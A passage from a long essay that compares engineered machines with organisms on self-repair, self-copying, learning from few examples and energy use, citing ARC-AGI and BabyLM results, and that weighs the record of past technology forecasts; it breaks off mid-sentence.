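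| 7th (the best) | 230% | 74% |
| 100th | 180% | 58% |
| 505th | 100% | 32% |
| 1,000th | 60% | 19% |

A wing designer cares about the middle column, because the wing would otherwise contain the plain composite. The last column is closer to what people mean by healing, and by that measure the best repair is about as good as the one in 2001. The material wears out because broken bits of fiber collect in the crack and the chemical reactions that bond the strips to the layers fade.

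Turicek and colleagues estimate that, with one repair every three months, the composite would stay at least as tough as the plain one for over 125 years. This estimate assumes that a century outdoors would do no more harm than 40 days in a laboratory. The material cannot mend broken fibers, and a real aircraft would need sensors to detect the damage and switch on the heat. One member of the team founded a company that licenses the patent.

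### Concrete that seals itself

Ordinary concrete can close cracks up to about 0.1 millimeters wide, as leftover cement reacts with water. Engineers at Delft University of Technology raised that limit by mixing in dormant bacteria and food. When a crack lets in water, the bacteria become active and produce limestone, which fills it. Mors and Jonkers (2020) report in *Bacteria-based self-healing concrete* that 15 kilograms of the mixture per cubic meter of concrete seals cracks 0.8 millimeters wide in up to two months. A more recent review, *Microbially induced calcite precipitation (MICP)*, gives 2 millimeters as the laboratory record.

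The concrete has been harder to test in use. The Delft team added the bacteria to three of a wastewater tank's 15 panels and to half of a water reservoir. After three years, none of the tank's panels had cracked. After more than a year, the reservoir had only a few hairline cracks, none of them leaking and all in a wall without bacteria. The concrete with bacteria had no cracks to heal, so the trials showed only that the additive did no harm.

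Sealing a crack also does not always fully repair the concrete. *Perspectives on the incorporation of self-healing in the design practice* (He, Sayadi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of how salt gets into cracked concrete and found that healing reduces the amount that enters but does not always restore the original resistance.

This is a shared win for evolution and design, like the pointy stick. Engineers chose the species, fed it and kept it alive inside concrete, but the bacteria's chemistry for making limestone evolved long before there were engineers.

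### Robots that carry on and robots that rebuild

In 2015, researchers in France and the United States gave a six-legged robot a store of about 13,000 ways of walking, computed in simulation. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried a few of the most promising gaits and was limping along within two minutes. The leg stayed broken, so this is closer to a dog learning to walk on three legs than to a salamander regrowing a limb.

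In *Robot metabolism* (2025), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues built robots that replace parts. The robots are made of motorized bars that extend from 28 to 43 centimeters and have a magnet at each end. Three bars joined into a triangle and three into a star. The triangle absorbed the star, and the combined robot crawled off a ledge and folded into a pyramid. The pyramid then picked up a seventh bar as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two thirds faster.

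In another test, one bar simulated a failure and let go, and the robot picked up a spare and walked on, all in about seven minutes. A person steered every robot from a keyboard. Folding the first pyramid took dozens of attempts, during which the team kept adjusting the obstacle course. Simulated bars moving at random never formed a pyramid in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each.

Wyder and colleagues define robot metabolism as growth without physical help from other kinds of machine, using only energy and robot parts. Their robots grow by that definition, but each bar, which costs more than $200 in materials, comes with its motors, battery and processor already built in, whereas an animal makes its cells from food.

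### Von Neumann's copying machine

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. It needs a constructor that can build anything from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller that runs both, and a description of all three. The controller first has the constructor read the description and build a new constructor, copier and controller, then has the copier duplicate the description, and finally puts the duplicate into the new machine.

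A machine can copy itself by using its description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy without reading. Without the copying step, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on forever. Cells turned out to work the same way. Ribosomes build proteins by following instructions copied from the genes, while other enzymes duplicate the DNA without interpreting it.

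Von Neumann first imagined his self-copying machine floating in a reservoir of ready-made parts. This left out the problem of making the parts, which has since proved harder than assembling them.

A 1980 NASA summer study took up the problem of self-copying. Robert Freitas, who designed the artificial blood cell, helped edit its report. The study proposed landing a 100-ton factory on the Moon that would mine the soil and build a second factory in about a year. If every factory did the same, one would become about a thousand in ten years. The planners used "closure" to mean the share of its own needs that a factory could supply. They expected a factory to make most of its parts by mass and import the most difficult ones, such as computer chips, from Earth.

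Nobody has built the factory, but *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes a current attempt to design one, with 3D printers as the constructor. Molecular assemblers, which would copy themselves atom by atom, have also only been proposed. The self-copying systems that engineers have built depend on ready-made parts or living cells, as the table shows.

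| System | What it did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Cube robots, 2005 | A stack of four cubes built another stack in about two and a half minutes | Finished motorized cubes, placed where the robot expected them |
| RepRap 3D printer, 2008 | Printed about half its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts | Motors, electronics, metal rods, plastic and someone to assemble it |
| Clusters of frog cells, 2021 | Swept loose cells into new clusters for a few generations | Living frog cells |
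| Motorized bars, 2025 | Grew from six bars to seven and replaced one | Finished bars and an operator |

*Toward Growing Robots*, a survey of work up to 2018, lists other examples, all of them proofs of concept. In one, electronic tiles float on a table and join into copies of a pattern. *Self-Concern Across Scales* distinguishes self-replication, which is assembling a copy from supplied materials, from self-production, which also includes making those materials. Robots have done only self-replication.

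### When industry counts as part of the machine

A defender of design can say that industry is to a car what the body is to a cell. Industry repairs cars and makes more of them, so machines already repair and copy themselves if we draw the boundary widely enough. A commenter on *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* made a similar point in 2007. A good machine shop with a smelter and a set of blueprints could probably make all its own parts. It would need human workers, but some insects cannot reproduce without a host either.

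Organisms are less self-sufficient than they look. A caterpillar cannot make all the proteins it needs from air and soil, so it has to eat a plant that has already done much of the synthesis. Depending on a living thing therefore should not disqualify a machine.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, industry includes the people who design, operate and mend everything in it, and people are a product of evolution. A system that needs their help to copy itself is therefore a joint achievement of design and evolution. Second, drawing the boundary this widely makes the system very large and slow to grow. The smallest group of mines, chip plants and workshops that could make another of itself is unknown but certainly enormous, while a butterfly weighs about half a gram. A world economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while a gut bacterium in good conditions doubles in 20 minutes.

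The reply also fails in places people cannot reach. *Robot Metabolism*, Columbia Engineering's press release about the motorized bars, argues that robots must learn to look after themselves because people cannot be relied on to maintain the growing number of machines.

The sheet below compares a single organism with a single machine. If it included industry, machines would match organisms on how much they can repair and copy, but would still trail on the size and speed of copying.

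| Entry | Self-repair | Growth | Self-copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best organism | Planarian, newt | Any large animal or tree | Bacteria for speed |
| Best machine | Heated composite; hard disk for data | Motorized bars | RepRap, cube robots |
| Amount | Organisms, who replace whole parts; machines for stored data | Organisms; trillions of cells from one, against seven bars from six | Organisms; complete copies, against about half the parts |
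| Speed | Machines, for cracks: an hour against weeks | No fair comparison | Organisms, if making the parts counts |
| Number of times | No fair comparison; 1,000 for the composite and 18 for the newt's lens, neither at its limit | Does not apply | Organisms |
| Supplied from outside | Organisms need food, water and air; the composite needs heat and a damage sensor | Organisms need food; the robot needs finished bars and an operator | Organisms need food; machines need finished parts |
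| Reliability | No data for machines in use | Organisms | Organisms |
| How the gap is moving | From one repair in 2001 to 1,000 in 2026 | Small demonstrations | Little change in the parts machines can make |

### Why machines trail

One explanation is that engineers seldom need these abilities because replacing a part is cheap. The price of self-healing concrete supports this. ENR's *A Cure for the Common Crack* reports that the bacteria added about 50% to the cost of a cubic meter, and that contractors told Jonkers they could never sell it. Jonkers replied that concrete is only about 1% of the cost of construction, so the bacteria add about half a percent to the total. But replacement is not always cheap. Mors and Jonkers note that a Dutch water authority spends half its budget on maintaining what it has, and a thorough structural inspection of an airliner can take 6,000 hours of labor.

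Malmesbury (2025) suggests in *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* that people cannot build a butterfly because it is too simple, meaning that its complete description is short. The genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* would take up 1.25 megabytes on a computer, while Microsoft Word takes up 2.1 gigabytes.

Natural selection keeps genomes short because copying errors destroy long ones. Suppose a message of *L* characters spreads by copying, with *T* copies each time and a chance *μ* of an error in each character. The message lasts only if at least one copy is perfect on average:

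*T* × (1 − *μ*)^*L* ≥ 1

If a message is copied ten times with a 1% error rate per character, it can be at most 229 characters long and still last. A 280-character message averages 0.6 perfect copies, so it dies out. Doubling the maximum length requires squaring the number of copies, from 10 to 100. More accurate copying would also allow longer messages, but once errors are rare, a further improvement saves so few offspring that chance outweighs the benefit.

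Malmesbury calls the mathematics metaphorical, and readers found problems with the comparison between a genome and Word. A genome is useless without a cell to interpret it, just as a program is useless without a computer. Word is also far longer than it needs to be. Programmers who tried to save space fitted a three-dimensional shooting game into less than 100 kilobytes. Malmesbury conceded to another reader that people can invent very simple mechanisms too.

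The idea is still relevant to self-copying. An ordinary product can contain a thousand kinds of part because a thousand suppliers make them, but a machine that copies itself must be able to make every kind it contains. Each added kind of part may require another tool, which the machine must also be able to make.

The remaining explanation is that the job is hard. Making a motor or a chip takes pure materials and precision that a small machine cannot easily provide, while a cell works with molecules that largely assemble themselves.

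These explanations lead to different predictions. If cheap replacement is the reason, self-repair should spread first where replacement is expensive. There are signs of this. TU Delft's *First railway project using Delft developed self-healing concrete* describes a 25-meter wall in a Dutch railway tunnel where bacteria in the concrete allowed 35% less horizontal steel. If simplicity matters most, machines with fewer kinds of part should come closer to copying themselves. If the job is hard, even well-funded projects should get stuck on the same few parts.

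The RepRap printer, the cubes and the bars can't make their own motors and electronics, which fits the last prediction. But none of them had the budget of an aircraft program, so lack of demand would produce the same result. A serious attempt at a lunar factory would distinguish the two explanations, because replacement is never cheap on the Moon. For repair, the evidence suggests that low demand is only part of the answer, since 25 years of work on expensive structures has produced materials that heal only one kind of damage and need outside help to do it.

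### Whether unattempted functions count

Under the rule for functions that only one side performs, self-repair and self-copying both count as losses for machines. Growth is less clear. It would be no advantage in a car that took 15 years to reach full size, but a space station that could grow from a small package would save many launches.

A defender of design might say that engineers have not lost to evolution on growth, because they have barely tried to make machines grow. Evolution would then deserve a similar excuse for the absence of diamond in animals' skin, because no series of useful steps led to it. Yudkowsky and Soares count that absence against evolution.

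The fairest solution is to include these functions in the count and record how much work has gone into each. Suppose machines lead in 40 of 100 functions, and engineers have hardly attempted 15 of the other 60. Machines then lead in 40% of all functions and 47% of those engineers have seriously attempted. The 40% describes what machines can do now, while the 47% is a better guide to what engineers achieve when they try, although it is biased upward if they avoided the 15 because they expected to fail.

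## Adding the missing cases: learning from few examples

Children learn to talk from millions of words, while large language models, the programs behind chatbots, train on trillions. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* calls this a striking asymmetry, and until recently it was one of the best arguments for evolution over design. Like the other added cases, this example was hand-picked.

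Writers often confuse three measures of how efficiently a learner picks up a new task: the number of examples it needs after earlier learning, the total experience it needs from the start, and the energy it uses. A cook with twenty years' practice may learn a new dish from one recipe, but her total experience includes those twenty years of cooking, and her energy use includes the food she ate during them. A machine could do better than her on one measure and much worse on another.

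### One example of a letter

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published the best-known test of learning from one example. Their data set, Omniglot, has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Participants looked at one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 characters drawn by someone else. They chose wrongly 4.5% of the time.

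A program that Lake and his colleagues wrote for the task chose wrongly 3.3% of the time. It treated each character as a series of pen strokes and had learned from 30 other alphabets how people tend to draw. It could also draw new versions of a character, which judges told apart from human drawings only 52% of the time. An ordinary neural network trained on the same alphabets made three times as many errors as people.

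A machine therefore matched people at this task more than ten years ago, but it could do nothing else, and it succeeded only because its designers had supplied the idea of strokes. The people also had relevant experience, since they had been reading and writing for most of their lives.

### Rules from a few worked examples

The ARC-AGI tests cover a wider range of rules. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first in 2019, and a harder second version followed in 2025. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that specialist knowledge helps as little as possible.

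In December 2025, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model solved 37.6% of the harder puzzles at $2.20 per puzzle. A system built around another model solved 54% at $30 per puzzle. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on the harder puzzles and 98.5% on the original ones, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The foundation also holds a contest for programs that run offline, without help from a commercial model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner solved 24.03% of the harder puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner solved 91.25% a year later.

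The commercial models learn the rule from worked examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives them, and apply it without any change to their internal settings. This also works on material other than puzzles. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences in Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Unlike a person, who may remember some of the grammar for years, a model loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless other software stores it.

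*ARC Prize 2025* warns that a high score can also reflect a model's prior training. A model trained on many similar puzzles has less to learn from the three examples it is given.

Some researchers avoid the problem by training models from scratch. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card, with no text or pictures, using only about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles. It solved 44% of the original puzzles but only 7% of the harder ones. Faisal mentions another small model trained from scratch that reached 35.69% on the harder ones.

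### Games without instructions

The interactive version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to experiment to work out the goal and then reach it, usually through six to ten levels. The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success, so trying everything lowers the score. Chollet (2026) reported at the launch that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

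The table shows later scores from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's results page, and Faisal.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the maker's memory tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% | No data |
| July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 7.78% | No data |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% | No data |
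| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model keeps between moves only the notes it chooses to write down. The memory tools also preserve its earlier reasoning and compress long histories. OpenAI described the effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first of six levels, but GPT-5.6 completed all six with the tools switched on. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game completed it.

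The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, because every model plays under the same conditions. The memory tools seem fairer for comparing machines with people, because a person remembers what she was thinking a moment ago without writing it down, and nobody would test her with that ability removed.

The human results need to be read just as carefully. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests of 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game they saw. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. But on the 25 public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and 12 of the 14 people who played one of the games failed to finish it.

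The foundation also revised or dropped games that proved too hard for people. This selection on the outcome favors people, because a game that machines could solve and people could not would never have entered the test. The benchmark for actions also favors people, because it is the median for each level among only the players who finished that level.

Even against that benchmark, GPT-6 Astra with the memory tools used fewer actions on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient with actions even after machines learned to finish the games. Machines now match people at learning new puzzles and games of this kind from a few examples, and do better than most people on this test.

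This does not extend to every kind of task. The games follow fixed rules and have definite endings. GPT-6 almost always failed when it had to control robot hands on unfamiliar tasks. The companies could also practice on the public games, while the human players had no preparation.

People are still much cheaper. The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games off its public list. If Astra played half of those, its 99.9% run cost about $340 a game. People received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more if they finished it.

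### A child's quantity of words

Language allows the best comparison of total experience from the start, because researchers can count the words that children and language models receive. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) uses recordings from microphones and head-mounted cameras to estimate that a child hears 1,537 words an hour. At 12 waking hours a day, that makes about 561,000 words a month, or 34 million by the fifth birthday. In the study, the typical spread between children is a factor of 1.71 in either direction, which gives a range of about 20 to 58 million words.

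Other estimates depend on how many hours a day are counted and whether overheard speech is included. *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (2018) gives 18-year totals of 32 million words for a slow rate and an eight-hour day, and 142 million for a faster rate and a 12-hour day.

A large language model trained on ten trillion words has read about 300,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. The model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, so the ratio overstates how inefficiently it learns to speak. A fairer test is to train a model on as many words as a child hears and measure how well it does.

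The BabyLM challenge has done this every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) limits this year's two standard English tracks to 10 million and 100 million words of training text. At the rate above, a child hears 10 million words by about 18 months and 100 million by nearly 15 years. Entrants may show a model the text up to ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

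The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results from several years. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score a little under 90%, and the majority answer of 20 people is right 96% of the time.

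Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, so the 86% model needed roughly two or three times as many words as a child to come close. Its training text also differed from what a child hears, since only about a tenth was speech to children and part of the rest was textbook-style writing that a much larger model had produced.

*A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* describes the best such models as close to human in grammar. That is reasonable for the average BLiMP score but not for rarer constructions. Bazin and colleagues cite a test of the constructions linguists argue about most. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on it, compared with 50% for guessing. Even with 50 million words of training, models did hardly better than chance at forming questions. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language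 and Cognition* notes that children handle basic questions by the age of two.

This year's results do not change the conclusion much. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the 10-million-word track on September 8, which was developed by an automated research system. Models are ranked by the average of nine scores, including reading behavior and everyday knowledge, and the leader averaged 42.25. Ten leading entries scored 67% to 73% on grammar, below the 81% of the earlier winner, which had no limit on repeated reading. They scored 36% to 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5%.

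More text helps, but not enough to close the gap. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the highest score in the 100-million-word track on another test of basic world knowledge, 59.5%, where guessing would give about 50%.

The models also seem to learn differently from children. Bazin and colleagues found that a model trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better than one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They conclude that children and language models learn on different principles. As children grow, they learn more from each word they hear, while language models do not.

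Children take in more than words. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much data as the largest language models had read. But much of this visual data is nearly the same from one second to the next, and children who are blind from birth learn to talk at close to the usual age, so sight cannot explain most of the gap between children and models in learning language.

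### Whether evolution counts as training

A newborn's brain is already organized, while a language model starts from random numbers. If evolution did part of the child's learning in advance, a count that begins at birth misses some of that learning, and how much it misses depends on what one counts.

One way to estimate how much information the brain inherits is to measure the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each takes two bits to store, for a total of 775 megabytes. At six bytes a word, that equals 129 million words of text. Only some of the genome concerns the brain, so the figure is an upper limit.

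Another way is to count the evolutionary search that produced the genome. Suppose people have talked for 100,000 years, or 4,000 generations of 25 years, and each ancestor heard 168 million words by age 25. One line of descent would then have heard 670 billion words. But selection works on populations, and a common estimate for much of human prehistory is about 10,000 breeding adults. Over those 4,000 generations, a population of that size would have heard 6.7 quadrillion words.

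| What counts as the child's experience at age five | Words | Compared with ten trillion for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard since birth | 34 million | Model used 300,000 times as many |
| The same, plus the whole genome as text | 163 million | Model used 60,000 times as many |
| Words heard by one line of ancestors | 670 billion | Model used 15 times as many |
| Words heard by 10,000 people in every generation | 6.7 quadrillion | Model used a 670th as many |

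Adding the genome reduces the ratio only fivefold, but adding the ancestors can reverse it.

Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out grammar from examples alone, so they must be born with constraints on what a language can be. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* mentions one such bias that critics point to, a built-in tendency to look for nested structure in sentences. If the critics are right, part of a child's grammar came from natural selection, while a language model has to learn it from text. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared a model's initial training to a crude version of evolution. Comparing a child's five years with a model's whole training would then count the model's version of evolution but leave out the evolution that shaped the child.

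Bazin and colleagues give this side some support. They reject some researchers' claim that BabyLM results refute Chomsky, because models still need far more text than a child to do consistently well. They also argue that the results do not prove him right, since a better learning method might succeed without any built-in grammar.

However, the ancestors' 6.7 quadrillion words were not training in the ordinary sense. Training adjusts a model after every batch of text, but selection depends only on who left offspring. Nothing an ancestor learned passed into the genes, and most of what people learned from those words was lost when they died. A helpful mutation can take thousands of generations to spread, so 4,000 generations leave time for many such mutations to spread at the same time, but few to spread one after another.

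If evolution's search counts toward the child's total, it also counts toward the machine's, because people designed the machine and wrote the text it learns from. The machine's total should also include all the failed experiments of the engineers who developed it. If the count goes back far enough, a machine that learns from human writing can never have used less search than the writers did.

Where to start counting depends on the claim. To compare two finished learners, counting should start at birth for the child and at the first training step for the machine, and by that count the child needs far fewer words. The flight comparison likewise left out factories and breeding. A claim about how quickly design and evolution produce good learners has to include the time each spent producing them. Design then looks fast, because evolution needed hundreds of millions of years to produce brains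 and engineers have worked on learning machines for about 70 years.

A defender of machines could go further and count a model's initial training as part of its manufacture, since users receive it already trained, as an airline receives a finished aircraft. The same argument would also exclude what people learn in childhood. Only the examples needed for a new task would then count, and by that measure machines match or beat people on puzzles and games.

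### Energy

People use far less energy than the best models when both learn a new task. ARC Prize assumes the brain runs on 20 watts, which comes to about 3.3 watt-hours per game attempted. Nobody has published how much energy Astra used, but its price allows a rough estimate. If electricity made up only 1% of the $340 price per game and cost 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, Astra used 17 kilowatt-hours per game, about 5,000 times as much as a brain.

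People also use less energy than large models when all learning from the start is counted. A child's brain running at 20 watts uses about 900 kilowatt-hours in five years. Researchers estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 1.3 million in 2020, and today's leading models are much larger. But one trained model can serve millions of users, while every child has to learn separately, so the machine can use less energy per user.

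Small models reverse the result. Vakde's model trained for an hour and a half in total on a graphics card rated at 575 watts, which comes to less than one kilowatt-hour. A brain uses that much energy in less than two days. However, the model can only attempt grid puzzles, and it fails more than half of them.

### The completed sheet

The table separates a learner with earlier experience from one that starts at birth or with random numbers.

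| Entry | New task after earlier learning | Learning from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Best organism | People | Children |
| Best machine | GPT-6.2 Astra; for robots, trained policies | BabyLM models; large language models |
| Examples or experience needed | Machines on puzzle games (about 2 in actions); people on physical tasks | Children; 34 million words by age five, against trillions for large models |
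| Success | Machines on puzzle games; roughly level on handwritten characters | Children; best model 86% on grammar pairs with 100 million words |
| Energy | People (perhaps thousands) | Children, against large models |
| Cost | People (about 20) | No fair comparison |
| Speed | No data | No fair comparison |
| Keeping what was learned | People | No data |
| How the gap is moving | On ARC-AGI-3, machines went from under 1% to 100% in eight months | Little change in grammar scores since 2024 |

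The date matters more on this sheet than on the others. In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was a good example of evolution beating design, by a factor of more than a hundred, but by September it was out of date. The number of words a child learns language from has lasted much better as an example. But it measures something different, and does not show that machines cannot learn a new rule from three examples.

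Like the robot-hand benchmark, tests of machine learning are biased against machines, and researchers also replace a test once machines have solved it. According to Faisal, ARC Prize is developing a fourth version of its test for early 2027, meant to measure the ability to invent ideas instead of applying them. Judged only by the newest test, machines would appear to be losing in almost any year.

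## Counting the engineering goals that never arrived

A list of machines that exist leaves out the machines that engineers promised and never built, just as a list of funds still trading leaves out the ones that closed. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the British historian David Edgerton makes a similar complaint about histories of technology, arguing that they follow the few inventions that became famous and neglect the many that failed and the older tools that most people went on using.

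Counting the failures requires a record made before anyone knew the results, such as a set of dated predictions. If an expert predicted in 1967 that a technology would exist by 2000, the prediction stays in the record whether or not anyone built the technology.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, an American military strategist, and Anthony Wiener published the best-known list of this kind in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. The list names 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of them.

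The American technologist Richard Albright later put the list to eight experts, in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). They rated each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% passed. The futurist Andy Hines was surprised by the low score, so he went through the list himself and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

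Muehlhauser considers whether Kahn and Wiener really expected nine in ten of the innovations on their main list of 100 to arrive. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. The top of that range is an 83% chance, so they must have thought the main 100 were even more likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

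Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, including health, materials, defense, aerospace and transportation. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, and no other field scored above 50%. The economist John Kay had noticed the same pattern shortly before the deadline, writing in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that electronics was the only area where someone extrapolating from the past would have expected too little.

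Albright attributes the success of computing to a trend already visible in the 1960s. Components kept getting cheaper and more capable, which let more people experiment with them, and their work helped continue the trend. One of the most quoted ratios between machines and organisms uses the transistor, so it comes from the one field where engineers mostly delivered what forecasters expected.

Two of the four worst-rated forecasts concerned human hibernation, one lasting hours or days and the other months or years. Ground squirrels hibernate for months every winter. The other two, digging with nuclear explosives and cheap defense against ballistic missiles, have no counterpart in nature.

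### Why scores run from 3% to 76%

Other forecasters have done much better or much worse than Kahn and Wiener, partly because the scorers used different rules.

The software engineer Dan Luu wanted a sample that did not depend on his own opinion, so he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to score. Of the predictions he could score, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the consultant Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil is often said to be 86% accurate. Luu then added, from memory, people with better records, such as Bill Gates, and he admits that this may have introduced biases. The second group can help show how good forecasters work, but not how common they are.

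Kott and Perconti (2018), two officials at the US Army Research Laboratory, report a much higher score in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the armies of 2020. Ten Army experts rated the forecasts, with partial credit for partly correct ones, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical effects, such as guns, vehicles and armor, averaged 0.65, a divide that Albright also found.

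Kott and Perconti counted a weapon as having arrived if someone had built and tested one, even if no army used it. That rule suits a study of what engineers can do, but it is easier to meet than a requirement that a technology be cheap or common, which some of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts included. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to judge. Vague forecasts are common, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* contrasts them with usable ones, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

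Kott and Perconti describe a much stricter rule used by Fye et al. (2013). A forecast succeeded only if its error was at most 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A prediction made in 1980 for 2000 would have to come true between 1994 and 2006. Forecasts for more than ten years ahead met this test 14% of the time.

Japan has the longest record of technology forecasts. Since 1971, its government has regularly asked thousands of experts when particular technologies will arrive over the following 30 years. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had at least partly come true.

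Much of that 70% consists of topics that were only partly realized. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所, compares how many topics from each survey had been realized about 20 years later. The share of fully realized topics fell from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth, while the partly realized share rose from 36% to 58%. One reason is that later surveys asked more often whether something would be in widespread use, which is hard to judge. The institute's latest count, *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covers 1,596 topics from the 1990s and again finds that about 70% were realized in full or in part.

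The first survey's score also reflects selection on the outcome. According to NISTEP, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, assessors considered 530 of the survey's 644 topics and found 64% at least partly realized. They included every topic forecast to arrive before 1991, but included topics with later dates only if they had already come true. If none of the 114 omitted topics had arrived, the share for all 644 would be 53%.

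| Forecasts | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100, rated by Albright's panel | Average rating of "good" or better | 45% |
| The same 100, rated by Hines | Clearly happened by 2000 | 49% |
| 81 military forecasts, Kott and Perconti | Built and tested, with partial credit | 76% |
| Japan's fifth survey, after about 20 years | Fully realized | 10% |
| The same survey | Fully or partly realized | 68% |
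| Forecasts more than ten years ahead, Fye | Right to within 30% of the waiting time | 14% |
| Kurzweil's predictions, Luu | Correct in the scorer's judgment | 7% |

These lists of predictions all omit inventions that nobody predicted, a gap that Kott and Perconti call the more profound limitation of their work. A list of existing machines includes those inventions but omits the predicted ones that were never built, so finding out how often design succeeds requires both kinds of list.

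### Why goals go unreached

Engineers could have reached some of the goals that were never met. Kay points out that automated grocery stores, another of the 1967 forecasts, were technically feasible by 1998 but people did not want them. Yokoo reports that technical problems were the most common reason for failure in the Japanese surveys and accounted for more than three quarters of the unrealized topics in medicine. Cost often blocked energy, transport and space projects, and in communications another technology sometimes did the job first. A count of what engineers can do should record the reason for each miss and leave out goals that failed only for lack of interest.

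The expected dates for some goals keep getting later. Respondents to the 1977 survey expected practical ways of stopping cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. The earliest expected date was 1999 in the 1982 survey, 2002 in 1987, 2007 in 1992, and 2023 in the survey completed in 2010. In each of these surveys, the goal was 13 to 17 years away.

An unreached engineering goal is a current loss for design against evolution when organisms already do the job, as squirrels do with hibernation. If no organism does it, the failure is evidence only about how often engineers keep their promises.

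### Four goals that organisms reached first

The total artificial heart, a blood substitute, nitrogen fixation at ordinary temperature and pressure, and artificial muscle are all late. These examples were chosen because they are late, so they cannot show how often engineers fail. Self-copying machines and robots that do housework could have been included for the same reason.

In 1964 the US National Heart Institute started a program to put a total artificial heart in a patient by about 1970. The surgeon Denton Cooley implanted one in 1969, but only for 64 hours, until a donor heart arrived, and the patient died soon afterwards. In 1982 Barney Clark, a retired dentist, became the first person to receive one meant to be permanent. He lived for 112 days, attached by hoses to a compressor the size of a washing machine. William Schroeder, who received the same model two years later, lived for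 620 days and had several strokes.

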